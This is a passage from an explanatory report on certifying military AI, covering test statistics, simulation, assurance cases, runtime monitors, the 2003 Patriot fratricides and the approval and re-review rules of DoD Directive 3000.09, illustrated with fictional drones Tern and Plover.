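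The Army office also considers how much control the software has. If a person can overrule the model, a looser limit on the same error may be acceptable than if the model acts alone. But this reasoning can be taken too far. Civil aviation grades software from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it has no effect on safety. de Cacqueray and colleagues give their target-recognition model an E because a human operator makes the decision. They still recommend the full development process, but for the sake of the mission rather than safety.

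That grade makes sense for the risk of the drone crashing, but much less for the risk to people near a misidentified target, since the operator may have little besides the model's output to go on. Military certifiers who borrow a civil scale therefore have to add harms it wasn't designed to measure. Mutuel's plans for the Army include adding civilian harm to the hazard analysis.

### The cost of coverage

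Suppose testers decide that Tern may miss no more than 1 percent of vessels, where a trial is one complete pass by the drone. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of *n* independent trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*.

Three hundred clean trials therefore support the claim that the failure rate is below 1 percent. A limit of 10 percent would take only 29 trials, and a limit of one in 10,000, which might suit a model that aims a weapon, would take about 30,000. The table shows what happens when testers require 300 clean trials in each combination and each trial takes ten minutes.

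| What the tests cover | Combinations | Passes | Flight hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every pair of levels | 16 | 4,800 | 800 |
| Every triple | 64 | 19,200 | 3,200 |
| Every set of four | 256 | 76,800 | 12,800 |
| Every combination | 1,024 | 307,200 | 51,200 |

Full test coverage would require almost six years of flight time for one drone. It would take longer in practice because testers can choose the drone's height but have to wait for the required wave conditions.

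Even the testing in the last row provides less assurance than it seems to. A combination with a true failure rate of exactly 1 percent still has a 5 percent chance of producing 300 clean passes. If all 1,024 combinations were that bad, about 50 would pass. To be 95 percent confident about every combination at once, testers would need 988 clean passes in each, or about a million altogether.

The test can also fail models that meet the requirement. A model that misses 0.5 percent of vessels, half the permitted rate, has a 22 percent chance of completing 300 passes without a miss. At 0.1 percent, the chance is 74 percent. Testers can allow some failures if they run more trials. For example, 473 trials with one failure support the same claim as 299 with none.

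Many real detectors fall far short of this standard. Even in winter, Zvook's acoustic model missed about 6 percent of drone clips. A more realistic claim for such a model is a miss rate below 10 percent, which 300 trials can support with up to 21 failures. The customer then has to decide whether a system that might miss one target in ten is good enough for the job.

All these figures assume independent trials, but video frames are not independent. If a model misses a boat in one frame, it will probably miss it in the next. As a rough correction, *n* images in groups of *m* count as *n*/(1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones, where *ρ* is the correlation within a group. For example, 300 frames, 30 from each of ten passes, count as about 19 independent trials if the correlation is 0.5. If the model makes no errors on them, the test supports only the claim that its error rate is below about 15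 percent. A test report that counts frames can therefore make a few days of flying look like much more testing than it was.

### What simulation adds

Simulation makes the larger numbers of passes practical. One computer running at a hundred times real speed could complete all 307,200 in about three weeks. Testers can also set any weather conditions, repeat a scene with one factor changed, and stage collisions without losing a drone.

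But a million clean simulated passes show only that Tern misses fewer than three vessels per million in simulated water. They are evidence about real water only if the model responds to both in the same way, and a difference too small for a person to notice may affect a network that has learned from incidental features. Engineers call this mismatch between simulation and reality the reality gap.

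The Department of Defense guidebook treats simulation as a complement to live testing. Testers should run the same cases both ways and compare the spread of the results as well as the average. If the results disagree, testers should look for the flaw in the simulation, fix it and repeat the affected runs. The guidebook also favours government-owned simulators, so that developers do not supply the simulator used to test their own product. Some autonomy software, however, runs properly only in real time, so its simulations cannot be sped up.

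For Tern, testers might fly the 16 combinations that cover every pair and simulate all 1,024. If the simulated and flight results match in those 16, the testers have some reason to trust the simulator in the rest, but it could still be wrong in combinations nobody flew. For example, if the programmers drew whitecaps without glare, the simulated results could match most of the flights but be wrong for small vessels in high waves under a low sun.

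### Writing the assurance case

The assurance case sets out this reasoning so that other people can attack it. It has three elements, according to Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*: claims, evidence and an argument connecting them. For Tern they might be:

- **Claim:** Inside its envelope, Tern 3.1 misses fewer than 1 percent of vessels at least 10 metres long.
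- **Evidence:** Tern missed no vessel in 4,800 live passes over 16 combinations, and fewer than 1 percent in each of the 1,024 simulated combinations. Records show that every test used version 3.1.
- **Argument:** The live passes cover every pair of conditions. The simulator agreed with them, so its results are a fair guide to the remaining combinations. The vessels in the tests resemble those in the patrol area.

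A reviewer can now see which step to question. The evidence may be accurate and the claim still false, for example if the test vessels were freshly painted naval launches and the patrol area is full of old wooden fishing boats. Richard and colleagues worry most about this kind of failure, in which the tests satisfy the process but nobody has examined whether the results apply in the field.

### What certifiers ask for

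The UK Military Aviation Authority's *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Safety Critical Systems* (February 2024) acknowledged that the standards needed to certify such systems did not exist. Until they did, the regulator's existing principles would apply, and developers would have to demonstrate reliability, robustness and fail-safe modes in proportion to the seriousness of each possible failure.

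The Military Aviation Authority's *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Systems and Equipment* (2025), a replacement notice issued in October 2025, is more specific but is still guidance. The regulator advises developers to define performance targets for the operating context and demonstrate that the system meets them, with a level of confidence that fits the risk. It recommends that early applications use models that remain fixed after training, within a defined operational design domain. It also suggests limiting how much depends on the AI, for example by adding conventional software that keeps the system's behaviour within bounds.

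Under the 2025 notice, when AI replaces or supplements an existing method, including human judgement, developers may instead be able to show that the new system is "Globally At Least Equivalent". The existing performance target must still be acceptable. If human lookouts find 90 percent of small boats, Tern would have to find at least as many.

Using human performance as the benchmark avoids arguing about an ideal standard, but a lookout and a system with the same number of misses can have different weaknesses. The lookout's misses might be scattered across a shift, while Tern might miss every grey inflatable, a pattern that an enemy could discover and exploit. There may also be no human figure to compare with. The Department of Defense guidebook recommends human performance as a benchmark but cautions that suitable standards do not always exist.

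A US Army safety certificate means that certifiers have verified that equipment is safe for soldiers when they use it as intended and in the intended environment, according to Mutuel. Separate certifications cover whether it meets its performance requirements and whether the Army can maintain it. Mutuel warns that the current safety requirements are probably not suited to AI. Her office had begun revising its software safety regulation, AMCOM Regulation 385-17, including the criteria for severity and for the software's control authority, and the level of rigour required for each combination of the two.

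The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets the rules for operational testing, which takes place under realistic conditions with real users. It took effect on December 9, 2024, and the Department of War's *DoW Manuals & Publications* page still listed it without amendments in July 2026. Its most distinctive requirement is that testers keep an independent dataset that the developers never see. The developers have a training set, a validation set for tuning the model, and a test set that they share with the testers. The independent set has no examples in common with these and includes both familiar and unfamiliar conditions.

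The test data is kept secret because a developer who sees it can tune the model to it, even without meaning to, and the score then stops predicting performance on other data. Feedback from repeated tests has a similar effect, because it gradually reveals what is in the hidden set. The manual provides for this set to grow over time.

Under the manual, testers also define the operational space and develop a rationale for the system's performance across all of it. The rationale can extend beyond the tests, as Tern's assurance case does, so this is compatible with the British regulator's view that testing correct function in all foreseeable conditions is infeasible. One of the manual's example measures of adequacy is whether the test data contain the interactions between features that occur in the field. Pairwise coverage is a limited attempt to ensure that they do. Testers must also assess how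 well users can predict the system's behaviour, including when it leaves its expected envelope.

These rules are easiest to apply to models trained by offline supervised learning, which learn from labelled examples before entering service and then stay fixed. ED-324/ARP6983, a draft aviation standard from the industry bodies EUROCAE and SAE, will focus first on these models. According to de Cacqueray and colleagues, the draft has developers specify, train and verify the model, then install it on the aircraft's hardware and verify it again. EUROCAE and SAE were still working on the standard in October 2025.

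The Pentagon manual likewise concentrates on supervised learning and excludes reinforcement learning and generative AI until test procedures for them mature. The Military Aviation Authority expects significant difficulty in certifying systems that adapt in service. Tern would fit all these rules, but a language model that helps officers compare strike options would fall outside the manual and the initial scope of the aviation standard.

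### Can anyone specify a battlefield in advance?

The main objection to operating envelopes is that war does not stay within stated conditions. A car company can survey the roads before it sells a car, and other drivers do not redesign their vehicles to confuse it, but an enemy will. De Cacqueray and colleagues point to decoys and infrared jammers, and warn that fast-changing operations can leave a model out of date. Secrecy is a less obvious problem, because a customer who cannot tell developers where or how the system will operate may receive a model built for the wrong domain, and trained and tested on the wrong data.

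Soldiers also change the conditions of use. The Department of Defense guidebook cites the GBU-12, a laser-guided bomb designed for fixed targets such as buildings. When crews needed to hit moving vehicles, they worked out techniques for doing so. Such improvisation is often valuable, and a strict envelope would have forbidden it until someone had tested it. But those crews could adjust to what they saw, while an autonomous system may have no operator to do so.

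An envelope can even help the enemy. If Tern stays on the ground in fog, raiders who notice the pattern will sail in fog. Keeping the envelope secret will not prevent this for long, because anyone can watch when the drones fly.

The solution is to narrow the claim to one that testing can support. Testers can show that Tern marks vessels of a certain size, in daylight, in one sea, for a trained operator who checks each mark, but nobody can show that it finds ships in wartime. Richard and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about a harder case, command systems built from AI agents that choose their own sources and tools. They reviewed 240 documented test practices and found no support for broad claims about such systems. Narrower claims remained possible if test methods mature and other conditions are met, including a bounded mission envelope.

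The guidebook describes a practical version of this called task-based certification. Testers certify a system for a few tasks and add others as evidence accumulates, much as a trainee pilot earns one qualification at a time. Tern might start with open water in daylight and gain approval for harbours a year later. This approach also helps officials deal with uncertainty about the enemy. They can approve Tern for areas without known decoys and withdraw that approval when decoys appear, without predicting what the decoys will look like.

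This reply is sound, but it can keep the certificate valid while making the system less useful. Suppose the sun is high enough for Tern during 40 percent of the hours in a year, visibility is good enough during 80 percent and the waves are low enough during 85 percent. If these conditions are independent, all three hold for 0.40 × 0.80 × 0.85, or about 27 percent of the year. For the remaining 73 percent, the navy needs another way to watch the sea, or its commanders will be tempted to fly Tern anyway.

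## How is a fielded system kept inside its envelope?

The navy could order its crews not to fly Tern in fog, or install software that keeps the drone on the ground when visibility drops below 5 kilometres. The software is the stronger safeguard because it works the same way when a commander is tired or under pressure. The means of keeping a system inside its envelope are, from strongest to weakest, hard limits, automatic takeover by a simpler controller, monitors that warn the operator, and orders and training. The stronger means work only for conditions that an instrument can measure, so the weaker ones have to cover much of an image-recognition model's envelope.

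### Hard limits

A hard limit is a rule, built into software or hardware, that operators cannot override during a mission. Tern could have several:

- A geofence compares the drone's position with a map of the approved sea and keeps it from crossing the edge.
- An altitude limit hides Tern's marks when the drone climbs above 1,500 metres.
- A timer ends each shift after four hours, and an expiry date disables the model 12 months after its tests.
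- A software lock refuses to load any model file whose digital signature does not match that of Tern 3.1.

Hard limits are only as reliable as their inputs. An enemy who transmits false satellite navigation signals can lure a drone across a border while its software still shows it inside its geofence. A list of permitted target classes has a worse weakness because the model assigns the class. If the list allows missile launchers and the model labels a bus as one, the list will not stop the weapon from attacking the bus.

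### A simple controller in reserve

A drone cannot simply switch off in flight when it reaches the edge of its permitted area, so something has to fly it away from there. Runtime assurance does this by adding a monitor and a simple, verifiable backup to a complex controller that nobody can fully verify. In one version, the Simplex architecture, the monitor gives control to the backup when the complex controller violates a safety property (Dutle, Muñoz and Crespo, 2024).

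The monitor has to act while the backup controller can still keep the system inside its envelope. Suppose a drone is flying towards its geofence at *v* = 20 metres per second and the backup can brake at *a* = 4 metres per second squared. Stopping takes *v*²/(2*a*) = 50 metres. If detecting the problem and switching controllers takes half a second, the drone covers another 10 metres, so the monitor's threshold must be at least 60 metres from the fence. Engineers can check this calculation without knowing how the complex controller works.

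ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), known as F3269, offers runtime assurance as an alternative to proving a complex function safe at the design stage, which makes the approach attractive for AI. The NASA work behind the standard used several monitors at once, which required rules for when safety takes priority over the mission and human life over the aircraft.

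Fighter aircraft already use the idea. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which the US Air Force began installing on F-16s in 2014, continually compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. When a crash is imminent, it rolls the wings level, pulls up and then returns control. It waits until the last moment because pilots would switch off a system that interfered with ordinary low flying. In 2016 it recovered an F-16 whose pilot had passed out in a hard turn. The pilot is the "complex controller" here, but the arrangement would be the same with a neural network flying the aircraft.

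The system works because height above the ground is measurable and pulling up is nearly always safe. Target recognition has no comparable measurement or safe default action. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) argues that a learned component may still behave unexpectedly, but that the architecture keeps this from affecting safety. This is plausible for a component that steers, but a monitor for one that identifies vessels would need its own reliable way to tell whether a label is wrong, and developers who had one could use it instead of the model.

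### Checking whether inputs look familiar

When no instrument measures a condition, engineers instead use monitors that examine the model's inputs. The simplest monitors check sensor health, for example whether the camera is delivering frames, whether the lens is covered and whether two position sensors agree. Out-of-distribution detection, a harder task, estimates whether an input resembles the training data, and so whether domain shift may have made the test results irrelevant.

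One common method measures distance inside the model. The last layer before the class scores describes each image *x* by a list of numbers, often about a thousand, called its features *φ*(*x*). Before fielding, engineers run the model on its training images, calculate the average features *μ*ₖ of each class *k*, and estimate a covariance matrix *Σ*, which describes how widely features normally spread around those averages in each direction. In service, the monitor calculates the distance from a new image to the nearest class:

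*D*(*x*) = minₖ (*φ*(*x*) − *μ*ₖ)ᵀ *Σ*⁻¹ (*φ*(*x*) − *μ*ₖ).

It raises an alarm if *D*(*x*) exceeds a threshold *T*. Engineers usually set *T* so that 95 percent of familiar images pass, which fixes the false-alarm rate at 5 percent.

This quantity is called the Mahalanobis distance, and the covariance matrix makes it useful. Suppose one feature normally varies by 1 unit around the average for tanks and another, independent feature by 5. A new image 4 units off in the first feature scores 4²/1² = 16, while one 4 units off in the second scores 4²/5² = 0.64, because tanks often differ that much in that feature.

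Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, found that the basic method can wrongly accept plain images, such as a black rectangle. These images often produce feature lists with small values, which the monitor treated as familiar on some networks, whatever the image showed. On three networks, it failed 5, 10 and 14 of 17 tests on artificial images that should have been easy to reject. Dividing each feature list by its overall magnitude before calculating the distance fixed all of these failures. A drone with a covered lens also sends black images, which is a good reason for a separate camera check.

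The improved method still did poorly on subtle differences. Müller and Hein tested it on networks trained to recognise 1,000 kinds of everyday object. At a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, it missed these shares of unfamiliar images:

| Network | Missed when the difference was obvious (wild plants) | Missed when it was subtle (close relatives of known classes) |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXtV2-B | 1.3% | 46.9% |
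| SwinV2-B | 1.6% | 62.0% |
| DeiT3-B | 3.1% | 62.8% |

The method missed an average of 34.9 percent of unfamiliar images across 44 networks and five image sets, the best result of any method compared.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that better formulas will not solve this. They trained a network to distinguish cats, aeroplanes and trucks, then tested whether feature distance could pick out dogs. In random pairs of one dog and one cat, aeroplane or truck, the dog had the more suspicious score only 53.7 percent of the time, against 50 percent for guessing. Training had never required the network to learn what separates dogs from cats, so its features did not record the difference. Using the model's confidence instead of distance doesn't help, because confidence can be low for a blurred picture of something familiar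 and high for something the model has never seen.

They also gave a detector an unfair advantage by training it on the features of both the familiar and the unfamiliar images, and it still could not fully separate the harder sets. Their criticism applies most clearly to new classes of object. A monitor on Tern might well detect an infrared camera or a snowstorm, but it could fail to distinguish a type of fishing boat missing from the tests from any other vessel.

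An enemy can also attack the monitor directly. Small, calculated changes to the pixels can make an unfamiliar image pass as familiar, or make a familiar one set off an alarm. Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, describe the leading detectors as highly susceptible to these attacks. Their defence adds random noise to many copies of each image, scores every copy and takes the median. Images with high, stable scores get a bonus, since the scores of unfamiliar images tend to vary more. On the measure that Li and colleagues used, where guessing scores 50, this defence outperformed earlier methods under attack by up to 40 points.

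Adding more noise protects the detector better against strong attacks but makes it less accurate when nobody is attacking. The defence also needs a separate pass through the network for each noisy copy, which matters on a small drone with limited computing power. The attacks tested were digital changes to small photographs. Someone who hides a launcher under a tarpaulin cannot control pixels as precisely, but does not have to keep the change small.

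### What an alarm is worth

If the system rarely leaves its envelope, most of a monitor's alarms will be false, as with the target detector in the patrol area. Suppose the monitor catches 95 percent of inputs from outside the envelope and wrongly flags 5 percent of those inside. If it checks 1,000 inputs, of which 10 are outside, it will raise 59 alarms on average, and about 50 of them will be false.

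An operator who takes 30 seconds to check each alarm will spend half an hour on them, including 25 minutes on false alarms. After a few shifts, dismissing alarms unread will seem reasonable, because five out of six are false. Connecting the monitor to an automatic shutdown would remove the operator's discretion, but the system would then shut down about 50 times without cause.

These figures are also optimistic. If the monitor performed as the SwinV2-B network did on subtle differences, it would catch about 4 of the 10 real departures and raise the same 50 false alarms, so 93 percent of its alarms would be false. Raising the threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss more real departures.

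Combining inputs over time works better. If the monitor alerts the operator only when at least five of the last ten images exceed the threshold, and errors are independent, the chance of a false alert in a set of ten images falls from 40 percent to about 1 in 16,000. In real fog, a monitor that catches only half of individual images would still trigger an alert in 62 percent of such sets. Errors in neighbouring video frames are not independent, so the images have to be some time apart. The method therefore suits lasting conditions, such as weather or a change of terrain, and is much less useful when a crew has one minute to identify a single aircraft.

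### Orders, training and the Patriot losses of 2003

Orders and training cover whatever the other means cannot, but they weaken over time. Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who worked on Patriot for over 35 years, gives an example in *Patriot Wars* (2017). Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, in which an operator must authorise each launch, and an automatic mode, in which the system fires unless an operator stops it. The automatic mode's logic came from Safeguard, a system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there would be no friendly aircraft to hit. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it advised units not to use the automatic mode. But ballistic missiles arrive too fast for semi-automatic control, so crews used the automatic mode against Scuds in 1991, and the Army later came to rely on it. Hawley warned of the danger in a 1992 paper.

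In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and none caused any damage. But coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, or more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon. The Board judged Patriot's software, displays and operating rules a poor match for these conditions, because they suited heavy missile attacks and crews had learned to trust the software. If Patriot had mistaken one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would have produced about four false targets alongside the nine real ones.

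The first loss came on March 22, when a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. According to the British inquiry, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot crew's screen showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar signals, coming straight at them. The battery sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically (identification friend or foe, or IFF) and got no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide, and the rules let them fire in self-defence.

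Almost every safeguard had failed before that minute began:

- The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered many types from around the world. The board thought they should have been much tighter and based on the known Iraqi threat.
- The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably in its power supply. Some power failures produced no cockpit warning, so the airmen did not know to follow the procedure for flying without IFF.
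- The battery could send encrypted IFF queries, but nobody had loaded the codes for the simpler mode that all coalition aircraft were using.
- Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States. The crew had only a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture.
- Training had taught the crew to fire early and trust the system, and had not focused on spotting false alarms.

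If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (American Forces Press Service, 2004) reports that the US investigation found no negligence and concluded that the crew had followed the rules. The orders they followed were wrong for the conditions.

After this loss, according to Hawley, commanders kept batteries in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby as a safeguard, so that nothing could fire until someone had taken a second look. On April 2, interference between radars created a false missile track. The officer directing the batteries ordered them to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare them. Because the batteries were still in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The missile hit a US Navy F/A-18 Hornet and killed its pilot, Lieutenant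 Nathan White.

The official account differs. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports a summary from US Central Command, which ran the war. In it, two batteries and their command centre each mistook the Hornet for a missile and grew more confident because the others agreed. The centre then ordered two missiles launched. The summary does not explain how they could confuse an aircraft with a much faster missile. Hawley's account does explain this, and he led the Army's later study of the crews' performance, but he published it 14 years after the event. Both accounts may be partly right. Two batteries with the same type of radar and the same software can make the same mistake, so their agreement was much weaker evidence than it must have seemed.

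### What changed afterwards

The British board recommended research into how the Tornado's IFF could fail. The commander who reviewed its report added that every aircraft should test its IFF with a controller after take-off, and that the cockpit warning should cover every type of failure. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) lists satellite radio links to higher headquarters, better software for classifying aircraft and missiles, and revised procedures. Trainees learned to question the system's classifications, but Hawley found that courses had barely grown longer and that similar errors still occurred in tests when events did not follow the script.

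Some of the technical fixes made the crews' job harder. The Pentagon test office's 2007 review, *Patriot / Medium Extended Air Defense System Combined Aggregate Program*, found that Patriot worked much better with other air defences than in 2002. But the new software increased some operators' workload and required more expertise than the Army's training standard provided.

Other air defences have since made similar mistakes. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two Navy jets over the Red Sea and hit one. *Five minutes of chaos* (Marine Corps Times, 2025) reports that the Navy's inquiry blamed the captain's "low situational awareness" and a team that could not help him regain it. In March 2026 Kuwaiti air defences shot down three American F-15Es (Toropin, *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East*, 2026).

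### When stopping is dangerous

A monitor or limit is only useful if the system has something safe to do when it triggers. This is easy for Tern, which can hide its marks, show the operator plain video and display a warning. A Pentagon directive requires an autonomous weapon that cannot meet its constraints to stop or ask an operator. That is sensible for a drone looking for tanks, but if a battery protecting a barracks stops, a missile can hit the barracks, as one did at Dhahran.

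After the Hornet was lost, the Air Force barred Patriot batteries from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for anyone to get permission, so the rule effectively took Patriot out of the war. The rule did no harm only because Iraq fired no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop.

A simple model shows why neither firing nor holding fire is a neutral default. Let *q* be the probability that a track is a real missile, *M* the deaths if it is real and the battery holds fire, and *F* the deaths if it is friendly and the battery fires. If interceptors always hit, firing costs fewer lives on average when

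*q* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

With the 28 deaths at Dhahran for *M* and a Tornado's crew of two for *F*, the threshold is 2/30, or about 7 percent. By this calculation, a battery should fire even at tracks that are probably friendly. No air force would accept that for long, because its pilots would stop flying near the batteries.

The model leaves out the option of waiting. Waiting ten more seconds may reveal a turn that no missile would make, but it lowers the chance of interception. Asking an operator also means waiting, and it works only if the operator can grasp the situation in the time left. Hawley doubts that people who have spent hours watching a screen can do this reliably. He quotes an Army general's description of the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

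The fallback should therefore depend on the threat. In a mass ballistic missile attack, the system may have to keep firing automatically, with friendly aircraft confined to safe corridors. If a single track might be an aircraft, the battery should check with headquarters before firing. Against a suspected anti-radiation missile, the battery can also switch off its radar. This removes the signal the missile is following, but the battery can no longer detect anything else.

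Whatever the choice, the fallback needs testing as much as the system does. The standby procedure of 2003 was a new configuration that commanders adopted in the eleven days between the two losses. If Hawley is right, they would have found the flaw by rehearsing the procedure once with the batteries in automatic mode, a false track on the screen, and an officer ordering the launchers to ready.

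## Who approves deployment, and which changes need a new approval?

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, requires three senior Pentagon officials to approve many autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. An updated weapon needs their approval again if it differs "substantially" from the one they approved. The directive does not define that word, so whether a weapon gets a new review can depend on who decides if an update is large enough to report.

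### The two senior reviews

Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further operator intervention. It is still autonomous if an operator can override it. With a semi-autonomous weapon, an operator selects the individual target or a specific group, such as one formation of tanks. An order to attack any T-72 in the area does not meet that test, because the T-72 is a type of target, not a specific group.

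The two reviews involve slightly different officials and ask for different evidence:

| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who must approve | Under Secretary for Policy, Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Under Secretary for Policy, Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment, Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
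| Human judgement | The design allows "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" | Demonstrations have shown that the weapon, its training and its procedures allow this |
| Testing | Plans exist for tests in realistic conditions, including enemy action | Tests have assessed the weapon in those conditions |
| Correction of faults | No separate requirement | Tests have shown that engineers can reprogram the weapon fast enough to correct unintended behaviour |
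| Monitoring | No separate requirement | A monitoring regime is in place |
| Law | Preliminary legal review | Completed legal review |

Developers cannot avoid the second review by calling a weapon a prototype, since the directive counts any operational use as fielding.

### Five grounds for a new review

An approval does not automatically extend to later versions. A modified weapon needs both reviews again if any of the following differs so much from the approved weapon that the new version falls outside the scope of the approval:

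- the system's algorithms
- its intended missions
- the environments in which forces intend to use it
- its intended targets
- the countermeasures that the enemy is likely to use

Only the first ground is about software. The other four describe conditions of use, so the directive covers the operating envelope as well as the baseline. The last ground is unusual because the enemy can trigger it. If the enemy starts building decoys, an approval that assumed none may no longer be enough, even though the weapon hasn't changed. Someone at the Pentagon still has to notice the decoys and revise the expectation.

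Whether the grounds apply to a change also depends on how the officials worded the approval. An approval for "armoured vehicles in open country" allows far more later changes than one for "T-72 tanks in desert, in daylight", so a developer who expects to make frequent updates to a weapon has a reason to ask for the broader wording. The directive does not specify how precisely an approval must state its scope, and reviewers who want the five grounds to have any effect should tie that scope to the conditions tested.

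### Duties after approval

Changes too small to require a new review still need testing. After a weapon's initial operational test, any change must go through appropriate verification and testing to ensure that it has not degraded critical safety features. The Pentagon's test office directs this work. The requirement also applies to semi-autonomous weapons, whichever procurement route they take.

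The directive's method for deciding how much to retest suits conventional software better than trained models. It relies on a weapon's operating states and a matrix of the possible moves between them. An attack drone might have four states: searching, tracking, attacking and returning. A new or revised state needs its own tests, and a change to the matrix may require a new operational test of the whole system. But retraining the drone's recognition model adds no new states or moves. It changes which images make the drone move from searching to tracking, and so could affect whether it tracks a passing lorry. Unless testers read the matrix as including the probability of each move, this change could fall outside the rule for whole-system tests.

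Monitoring is meant to catch changes outside the software. Before fielding, the three officials must verify that a regime exists to identify and address changes in the "operational environment, data inputs, and use" that could contribute to failures. The armed service that owns the weapon must also watch for changes in its design or surroundings that call for more testing. These requirements are the closest the directive comes to a rule on domain shift. They don't specify a detection method, and out-of-distribution detectors often miss subtle differences. The stated response to a warning is further testing, so a warning does not suspend the approval.

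The heads of the US combatant commands, which run operations in each region, must use these weapons in a manner consistent with their design, testing, certification, operator training and approval. The operating envelope therefore binds the commanders who decide where a weapon goes. They can comply only if they know what the tests covered, and they may not know if the weapon comes with only a one-page summary.

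### What the reviews leave out

Many systems do not need the three officials' approval. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt even if AI finds and ranks possible targets and recommends when to fire, as long as an operator makes the decision to select each target. An operator can satisfy this definition whether they approve forty recommendations an hour or study each one for ten minutes.

The directive also exempts weapons that defend bases, crewed vehicles and ships, or deployed drones against sudden or massed attacks. An operator must supervise them, and they must target equipment rather than people. A Patriot battery in automatic mode appears to fit this exemption. The exemption depends on a weapon's intended targets, and the Patriots that shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003 were meant to attack missiles. Exempt weapons still need ordinary procurement approval and the tests described above,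 and officials are supposed to document why no senior review was necessary.

A larger gap is that the directive does not apply to AI outside weapon systems. It would not cover Tern, the fictional ship-spotting model from earlier sections, or a language model that compares strike options, even though errors in either could lead to deaths. It also does not cover cyber capabilities, mines or unarmed drones.

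Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. The definition matters for updates because a software change that removes the operator's approval button turns a semi-autonomous weapon into an autonomous one. The directive requires a review when developers modify a non-autonomous weapon in this way, and it forbids commanders to make such a change without specific approval.

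The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior reviews in cases of urgent military need, at the request of any official who conducts them. The waiver covers the reviews and the list of things they must verify, including the monitoring regime, but not the separate section on testing. The directive sets no time limit for a waiver.

Congress has since required more disclosure. The defence authorisation act for 2026 gives the Pentagon 30 days to notify the defence committees of each waiver, stating the reason, the weapon concerned and the expected duration (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, *The NDAA*, 2026). An earlier act requires annual reports until the end of 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. Basumallik and colleagues point out that a waiver could outlast its expected duration without prompting a new notice, and suggest that Congress require one.

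### Four updates to one weapon

The word "substantially" causes most trouble when a real update arrives. Take Plover, a fictional drone with a warhead that circles over an area for up to an hour and attacks tanks without asking an operator. The three officials have approved Plover 1 for use in the desert. Its developers and users now propose four changes:

| Change | Ground for a new review | Does it need one? |
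|---|---|---|
| Retraining on 40,000 more desert images of the same tanks | Algorithms | Probably not, but the wording allows either answer |
| Adding truck-mounted rocket launchers to the target list | Targets | Yes |
| Sending Plover 1 to the Arctic with the same software | Environments | It should, though the wording leaves a gap |
| Compressing the model to run on a smaller chip | Algorithms | Only if its behaviour changes substantially, which takes tests to find out |

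Whether the extra training data changes the "algorithms" depends on what the word means. The network's structure and the training program are the same, but nearly every weight is different, and the weights determine which objects Plover attacks. A program manager could honestly describe the update as more of the same data, and a reviewer who saw only a slightly better overall score might approve it. But after retraining, Vilhurin and colleagues' drone detector scored slightly better overall while raising more than twice as many false alarms, and a false alarm in Plover is an attack on something that is not a tank.

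The rocket launchers are the easiest change to classify, because they add to the written target list. They also look like lorries, so Plover now has to tell the two apart, which its earlier tests never covered. Adding a new model of tank would be a harder change to classify. The target set is still "tanks", but the images differ, and Plover may do worse on them than on the launchers.

Moving to the Arctic could do the most damage, as a change of scene did in Liu and colleagues' radar experiments. The move does not change the software, so a change board that reviews proposed software versions would not consider it. The directive lists environments as a ground for review, but it applies the five grounds to "modified versions" and variants of approved weapons. A commander who ships unmodified Plovers north could argue that no modified version exists. The more natural reading is that an approval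 for the desert does not extend to the Arctic. Even if the commander's lawyers disagree, the duty to use a weapon consistently with its testing should prevent the move.

Compressing a model can change its behaviour, even though it looks like a purely technical step. Quantisation, a common method, cuts a model to a quarter of its size by storing each weight in 8 bits instead of 32. Eight bits can represent only 256 values. If the weights in one layer run from −1 to 1, neighbouring values are 2/255, or about 0.0078, apart, so rounding moves each weight by up to 0.0039. The Patriot failure also began with a number that did not fit into the available bits. The developers intend the compressed model to behave as before, and on average it usually does. But *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (Hooker, Courville and colleagues, 2019) found that compression can leave overall accuracy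 almost unchanged while disproportionately reducing accuracy on a small subset of images.

### Putting a number on "substantially"

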